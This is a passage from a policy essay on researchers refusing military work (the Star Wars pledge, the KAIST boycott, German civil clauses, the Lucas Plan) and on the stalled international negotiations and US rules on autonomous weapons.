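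Between 1985 and 1993, Congress gave the programme an average of 29 percent less than the government requested, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). The scientists' opposition may have contributed by giving sceptical legislators expert support. But GAO also called the requests unrealistic, so Congress might have cut them anyway. The programme's largest budget, $4.15 billion, came in 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades*, 1991), six years after most of the signatures.

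By 1993 the government had spent $30.4 billion on Star Wars. That May the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and gave priority to protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The collapse of the Soviet Union explains the change better than the boycott does. The government has since revived the idea as Golden Dome, a missile defence programme with about $24 billion in funding. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had awarded contracts for space-based interceptors, although physicists say such a system could need tens of thousands of armed satellites.

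### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened an AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. C4Defence's *Artificial intelligence research centre set up in Korea* lists the centre's first four projects as a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, pilot training and object tracking. Korean media said the centre would help develop autonomous weapons.

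More than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries responded with the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. The researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until the president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

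The organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, had privately asked KAIST for assurances more than a month earlier. KAIST gave those assurances within hours of the public announcement, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, less than a week after the letter's planned release.

KAIST could agree so quickly because it didn't have to cancel any of the centre's projects. It said it had no plans to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott won a public promise but didn't stop any weapon from being built. The researchers weren't asking KAIST to give up all military work. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), Walsh calls clearing minefields "a perfect job for a robot".

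Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it was "a bit extreme" to boycott all of KAIST over one laboratory (Crowder, 2018). But boycotting only the laboratory would probably have had little effect. The researchers could put pressure on KAIST because its other departments depended on visits, joint projects and a good reputation abroad.

KAIST's military work has grown since then. In 2020 its graduate school of AI signed a new research agreement with Hanwha Systems, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. By 2025 KAIST was running a centre for military swarm systems, where the missile maker LIG Nex1 worked on surveillance, interception and combat by mixed teams of people and machines. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation* describes their plan for another centre, for autonomous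 defence systems. KAIST will also support a planned defence ministry hub for AI agents, according to Jhoo's *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026). South Korea has a strong reason to want such systems because it is running short of young people to conscript.

None of these projects proves that KAIST broke its promise, since people could keep control of each of them. But the promise didn't provide for inspections or define "meaningful human control", so outsiders can't easily tell whether KAIST has kept it.

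### Civil clauses at German universities

Some German universities have a civil clause, a rule that commits them to civilian or peaceful research. Unlike the Star Wars pledge, the clause also applies to researchers who disagree with it. The academic senate of the Technical University of Berlin decided in May 1991 that the university should do no arms research, according to *Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre* (2026), an answer from the city's science ministry, the Senatsverwaltung für Wissenschaft, Gesundheit und Pflege. The trade union ver.di counts about 70 universities with civil clauses of varying scope, and two states, Bremen and Thuringia, have written them into law.

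Politicians have increasingly called for universities to do more military and security research since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, a critical account by Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026). In July 2025, the centre-right CDU's group in Berlin's parliament called for civil clauses to be abolished so that universities would be free to work with the armed forces under ethical and scientific standards (CDU-Fraktion Berlin, 2025). Rieck (2024), in *Zeitenwende?*, argues that the clauses put universities at a disadvantage against research institutes that don't have them, but he doesn't think military money would solve the universities' larger problem, which is that the states underfund them.

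Bavaria went furthest with a 2024 law that banned civil clauses and required universities to work with the armed forces whenever the state's science ministry decided national security made it necessary. In March 2026 the state's constitutional court struck down the requirement to cooperate, because only the federal government may legislate on defence, but left the ban in place. *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that only a university or faculty could have complained about lost self-government, and none had joined the case.

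The court added that the ban increases academic freedom, because a university can no longer stop inventors from offering their results to the military. That is true for researchers who want to make such offers, but those who would rather work at an entirely civilian university lose the means of creating one.

The latest dispute was at the University of Kassel, whose clause committed research and teaching to exclusively peaceful goals and civilian purposes. In a student ballot, 82 percent voted to keep the clause. Hundreds of staff, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition to keep it, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff campaign. The university's senate voted to change it on 4 November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The campaigners say the draft removed the explicit reference to civilian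 purposes and would allow work with the arms industry.

Some supporters of the change argued that nobody can clearly separate civilian from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a senator from the union list, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses and that research should be judged by its purpose. His test works for many projects. Software that counts trees in satellite photographs has a civilian purpose even if an army later adapts it to count tanks. The test works less well for a general language model, whose developers may not have any particular use in mind.

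Stephan Theobald, a senator, appealed to academic freedom and the university's autonomy when he explained the change to Universität Kassel's civil clause in its podcast *Zivilklausel*. *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), from the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), also says that universities decide for themselves how to contribute to security. That principle supports Kassel's right to change its clause, but it would equally support a Bavarian university that wanted to adopt one.

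It is hard to know how much military research the old clause prevented. The campaigners wanted the University of Kassel to add an elected ethics committee with binding powers (Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*), which suggests they didn't think the clause would be enforced without one.

### The EU's civilian-only rule

The European Union has applied a similar rule to far more money. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, initially required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The civilian-only rule covers a project's purpose, not every later use of its results. A team could win a grant for a drone that finds avalanche victims even if an army might buy it, but not for one designed to direct artillery fire.

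In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for 2028 to 2034. It could also fund dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. One of its schemes, which helps innovative companies grow, could fund projects aimed at defence. Research ministers supported dual-use projects that September, provided the programme limited them, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Agence Europe also reported that members of the European Parliament raised concerns about dual use two weeks later.

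In June 2026, the member states' governments set out their position in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). The European University Association says this text makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme and allows dual-use work even outside the calls for proposals dedicated to it. The association would rather limit such work to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. ERA Portal Austria (2026) describes the text's support for defence-related applications as limited. The text is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree before it can become law.

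Researchers who don't want to do military work can avoid dual-use money if it comes only from a few labelled funding calls, and still apply for the rest. But if any call may favour proposals with a military application, refusing could mean losing grants in fields that have little to do with war.

### The Lucas Plan

Pledges and civil clauses rule out certain work but don't provide alternative jobs. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that earned about half its income from military contracts, tried to create such jobs. Union representatives from across the company's factories had already formed a joint committee, called the combine, when managers announced restructuring and job cuts in 1974. Tony Benn, the industry minister, suggested that they write their own business plan, according to *The Lucas Plan*.

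The combine spent two years on the plan. It asked workers at every factory what they could make with their existing skills and machines, and consulted academics. It also looked for medical and other useful products that the company had abandoned to concentrate on military contracts. The plan, published in January 1976, contained more than 150 product ideas, including wind turbines, solar equipment, medical devices and hybrid power packs, which combine an engine with batteries. According to *Lucas Plan*, from the social movement archive MayDay Rooms, it also included market analysis, details of the company's staff and equipment, and a step-by-step plan for the change.

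The Lucas Aerospace workers aimed first to save their jobs and second to make socially useful products, according to their plan (Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee, 1976). So even people who had no objection to weapons had a reason to support it.

Managers rejected the plan and refused to negotiate with the combine, which the official unions had not authorised to bargain. The managers wanted to stay in aerospace and defence, which made some commercial sense because the government was a reliable customer and many of the new products would have needed investment and buyers that Lucas didn't have. The combine also accused managers of lobbying for defence orders at the expense of civilian manufacturing, according to Mc Loughlin in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*.

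The left wing of the governing Labour Party praised the plan, but some trade unions attacked it. MayDay Rooms concludes that the government and the unions couldn't put enough pressure on the company. Lucas never carried out the plan, though some of the workers later set up a centre for alternative industrial technologies. The workers had chosen plausible products, since wind turbines and hybrid engines have both become large industries, but their later success doesn't show that Lucas could have made money from them in 1976.

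Engineers proposing a Lucas Plan for a frontier AI company would need to persuade managers to turn down the military as an extra customer for a product the company was already making. They wouldn't need to propose other products to sell, as the Lucas workers did, because most of these companies already earn nearly all their money from civilian customers.

### Surveys of AI professionals

Petitions reveal little about the views of people who don't sign them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in 2019. Nearly 40 percent were neutral about working on Pentagon projects and 38 percent were positive, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). That leaves a little over a fifth who were negative. With a sample that small, each figure could be wrong by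 about eight percentage points even if the respondents were typical.

In CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, about 40 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to work on a military project if it had defensive applications or came with stronger commitments to safety and privacy. Those who knew the Pentagon better were more positive about it, perhaps because working with the military reassured them, or because people who dislike the military avoid jobs that involve it. Only a minority trusted the military to develop AI in the public interest.

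The RAND Corporation surveyed software engineers and other technical staff in 2021, and CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys. RAND asked how comfortable people were with particular military uses of AI, while the other survey asked whether they would work on them. Most of RAND's respondents accepted a range of uses, but about a third of those at three large technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal ones. The same person can answer the two questions differently. An engineer might be glad that a navy uses AI to stop incoming missiles and still not want to build the system.

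Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any of which could have changed people's views in either direction. The public in several countries now makes a distinction much like the one RAND found, accepting many military uses of AI but worrying most about weapons that kill without human control.

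### How refusal might work

Refusal could deprive a military programme of skills it can't replace. The Star Wars pledge didn't do this, because the Pentagon had ten proposals for every grant it could afford and said it needed few of the people who signed. Far fewer people can train a frontier model, so a refusal by a few hundred of them could do more damage. But an army could keep using the model it already has, and might not notice the effect until it needed a new one.

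Refusal can also damage a project's reputation. KAIST gave in to about 50 people from outside the university because it needed the respect of other researchers. An army depends much less on what academics think, so the tactic is likely to work better against universities, and perhaps companies that are trying to recruit, than against the military itself.

Sometimes delaying a military programme is enough, because five years later the threat it was meant to meet may have disappeared, as the Soviet threat did before anyone could deploy Reagan's missile shield. But delay is harmful when the threat is real. If engineers make a city's air defences two years late, missiles could kill people whom those defences would have protected.

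The physicists were probably most useful as a source of information. Two-thirds of those polled thought SDI was unlikely to protect the whole population, and 83 percent agreed that the Soviet Union could find ways around a system that worked against its existing weapons. Legislators couldn't easily have worked this out themselves. Scientists could tell them without refusing money, as the letter from the laboratories shows, but people who give up grants are harder to accuse of self-interest. AI researchers may find it harder to inform legislators, because much of the evidence about how a model performs in a war is classified, whereas physicists could base their criticism on published science.

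A common objection is that refusal leaves the work to less scrupulous people. Suppose an engineer on a coastal defence system insists on testing whether it can tell fishing boats from landing craft. If she resigns and her replacement skips the test, fishermen could die because she refused. This is a good reason to stay if her managers listen to her, but a poor one if they would skip the test anyway, because then she only makes the system look safer than it is.

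The objection also depends on the danger coming from work done badly. That is often true of a system with a legitimate purpose, such as defending a coast. But the physicists who refused Star Wars money believed that even a competent attempt at a missile shield would make nuclear war more likely. If they were right, careful scientists who joined the programme to improve it would have made matters worse.

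## The campaign for binding rules on autonomous weapons

Unlike an engineer's refusal to do military work, a treaty would bind every supplier in the countries that join it. Since 2013 a coalition called Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Most governments now say they want binding rules or are open to them. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia and the United States blocked the opening of treaty negotiations.

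### Ten years of talks

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for fully autonomous weapons to be banned before armies began to use them. The Stop Killer Robots coalition launched in London the following April. By October 2025 it had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, by its own count (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol had banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use, and campaigners hoped to repeat that success. Support for a ban grew slowly, from the 22 states counted in Human Rights Watch's *UN Killer Robots Talks Fall Short* (2017) to 30 two years later. By then the convention's members had endorsed a set of non-binding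 principles, including that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

At the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). A campaigner predicted that supporters such as Austria and New Zealand would start negotiations outside the convention, but five years later both were still seeking a protocol to it. Fortune (2021) reported that weapons able to pick targets without human oversight had started to reach battlefields.

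Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution. The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 with 152 votes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Russia and India were among the four countries that voted against it. In a vote a year later, Human Rights Watch counted 166 countries in favour and three against.

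The United States supported both resolutions but opposed the next one. Support in the Assembly's disarmament committee fell from 161 states in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) to 156 in 2025, with five against (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), then recovered to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These votes overstate support for a treaty, because the 2025 resolution only asked the Geneva talks to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". General Assembly resolutions also don't bind states, as Computer Weekly points out.

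### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that deliberately target people. The ICRC doesn't propose to ban all autonomous weapons.

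Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits. The ICRC has proposed restricting what they may attack, where and for how long, and requiring that a person supervise them and be able to step in. Under these rules, an unmanned boat that attacked only one class of warship, in a marked stretch of sea and for six hours, could be legal, but not if its software targeted people on deck.

This approach leaves some hard cases. A weapon that attacks lorries will also kill their drivers, and an army that wanted to hunt soldiers could program its drones to look for their vehicles. Predictability is a matter of degree, so a treaty would need to specify how much testing is enough.

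### What the November 2026 conference decided

In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to use the convention's next review conference to start negotiating a new protocol. Experts from nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

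Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate, 70 of them members of the convention. During the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The second count is higher partly because it used a looser criterion.

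The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this worked over the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

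On Friday night the majority gave up the promise of a protocol in return for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had used the same phrase when he addressed the conference. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

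The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

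Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is some progress, because the experts' previous task was to develop elements of an instrument and now they have to write one. But either Russia or the United States can block the outcome in 2028, as they did in 2026.

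### How campaigners banned landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners have got around the convention's consensus rule twice before. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited any willing government to write a separate treaty and sign it by the end of 1997. Campaigners brought mine survivors, surgeons and mine-clearance workers to the talks, and 122 countries signed that December. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted a treaty on them in 2008.

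The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty. Even so, members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly disappeared. The campaign's own researchers recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. The end of several wars also contributed to the fall, and casualties rose again with new wars.

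The bans had some effect on countries that hadn't joined. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. But the United States still sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved landmines for it the following year.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also led countries to leave weapons treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Over the following year, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never gave up either weapon. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

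The withdrawals support the argument from rivalry, because the countries that left were those most exposed to an armed neighbour outside the treaty. Around 160 countries remain, but most face no comparable threat, so their continued membership is weaker evidence that the ban would survive such a threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under the same pressure sooner, since Russia and Ukraine are already developing these weapons to use against each other.

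### Could the same method work for software?

The landmine treaty already bans a device in one mode and allows it in another, which seems hard to do for software. Soldiers can fire a Claymore mine, which shoots steel balls in one direction, with a switch, or they can rig it to a tripwire. Treaty members may use the switch, because a person then decides when to fire, but not the tripwire. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly distinguish between a drone that waits for an officer's approval to fire and one that doesn't.

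The cluster munitions treaty uses technical features to define which weapons it bans. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is heavy, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Those submunitions find their targets with sensors, so the exemption meant accepting a limited form of autonomy. Negotiators in 2008 accepted it because it reduced the danger to civilians.

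Other parts of the comparison with mines are weaker. Software is harder to inspect than a warehouse full of mines, and easier to change. Someone could add a tripwire to a Claymore by hand, but a software update could remove the human approval step from 10,000 drones overnight. Mines also maimed farmers for decades after they were laid, which gave campaigners extensive evidence and many witnesses. A drone strike leaves less evidence of whether a person or a program chose the target.

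The biggest difference may be military value. Many retired generals thought anti-personnel mines did their own side little good by the 1990s, so governments gave up a weapon of declining importance. Autonomy in drones, by contrast, is becoming more important, especially where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

The landmine treaty forbids members to help anyone with banned activities and requires them to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop a software firm in Vienna from building a banned weapon, but it would not bind a company in California unless the United States joined.

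### The case against a ban

Opponents argue that nobody could verify a ban, so honest countries would disarm while others cheated. The landmine treaty partly answers this objection. It has no permanent inspectors, but its members file yearly reports, which campaigners check against evidence from the field. For autonomous weapons, states could also require tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack, but outsiders would need access to those records, and few armies would allow that during a war. The difficulty of verification is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would restrain a determined cheat, but a treaty could still restrain governments that value their reputation or fear their own courts.

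Another objection is that human control can be too slow. Suppose a ship's radar detects six missiles 21 kilometres away, each flying at 700 metres a second. The crew has 30 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to assess each missile, three will hit the ship before anyone has assessed them. Only software can respond in time, and navies have used automatic defences of this kind for decades.

That objection defeats a total ban, but it is weak against the ICRC's proposal, which would allow weapons that shoot down missiles, within limits. An infantry attack on a trench whose defenders have lost their radio links is a harder case. Drones that could recognise soldiers by themselves might save the defenders, but the proposal would forbid them. Supporters of the ban have to accept that people on the side that obeys it would sometimes die as a result.

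The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise, as Cyprus Mail notes. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire at no risk to itself. Campaigners reply that an accurate weapon can still select the wrong person. Their objection is strongest where fighters are rare. Suppose software classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time, and a town has 50 fighters among 10,000 civilians. The software would flag nearly all the fighters but also about 100 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians. It would do much better on a battlefield with few civilians, and better at recognising tanks than people. Precision is therefore a stronger argument for the weapons that the ICRC would regulate than for those it would ban.

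The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, so Russia's claim that existing law is enough is partly right. But those laws were written for people who can judge whether a wounded soldier is surrendering, and they don't settle who is responsible when a program misjudges it. According to Jurist, most governments at the conference thought new rules were necessary for this reason.

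### American rules and proposals in Congress

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued two days after Human Rights Watch's 2012 report and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. An officer could exercise that judgment by deciding to launch a weapon into a particular area with particular instructions.

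Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before soldiers receive them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that its operators can understand it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against missile attacks on bases and ships. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive therefore doesn't forbid any category of autonomous weapon, including weapons that target people.

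The directive is also a policy, not a law, so the update the president ordered in June 2026 needs no vote in Congress. Congress has so far mainly asked for information. Earlier defence laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former Pentagon official, introduced a bill in March 2026 that would go much further. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using it to launch nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions resemble limits that Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon work for defending. No such ban was in force when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. Slotkin's bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it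 by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

Congress has come closer to restricting surveillance. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it. The bill was not written for military AI, but it would have addressed part of the gap that worried critics of OpenAI's contract.

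A statute would be much more effective than limits set by suppliers. Even under the any-lawful-use standard, a prohibition would apply to every company's model, so no rival could take over the forbidden work. It would also answer the complaint that private companies are making decisions that belong to elected governments. If Congress preferred to leave limits to contracts, it could protect suppliers by confining supply-chain-risk designations to sabotage and covert tampering. That would settle the legal question that divided the courts in Anthropic's case, but the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

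### How much military AI the rules would leave untouched

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, doesn't restrict the military use of autonomous weapons. It exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states have kept responsibility for their own security. A police force that bought a military face recognition system for ordinary policing would have to follow the act, but an army using the same system in a war would not. The exemption covers private suppliers as well as governments.

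Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI. Maven could still recommend thousands of targets for officers to approve. Armies could still use language models to analyse intelligence, plan campaigns, find weaknesses in an enemy's computers and move ammunition. Such a treaty would not have covered Unit 8200's archive of Palestinians' phone calls either, because an archive doesn't select and attack anyone by itself.

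The rules would matter most to companies such as Anduril that build drones and the software that runs on them. They would affect almost none of the work that frontier companies are publicly known to do for armed forces, which is mainly office tools, analysis and support for human decisions. A treaty that required meaningful human control could cover some of that work if it set a minimum standard for approving a target, such as time to examine the evidence and a real chance to reject the target. The states that kept "prohibitions and restrictions" out of the Geneva text are unlikely to accept such a standard.
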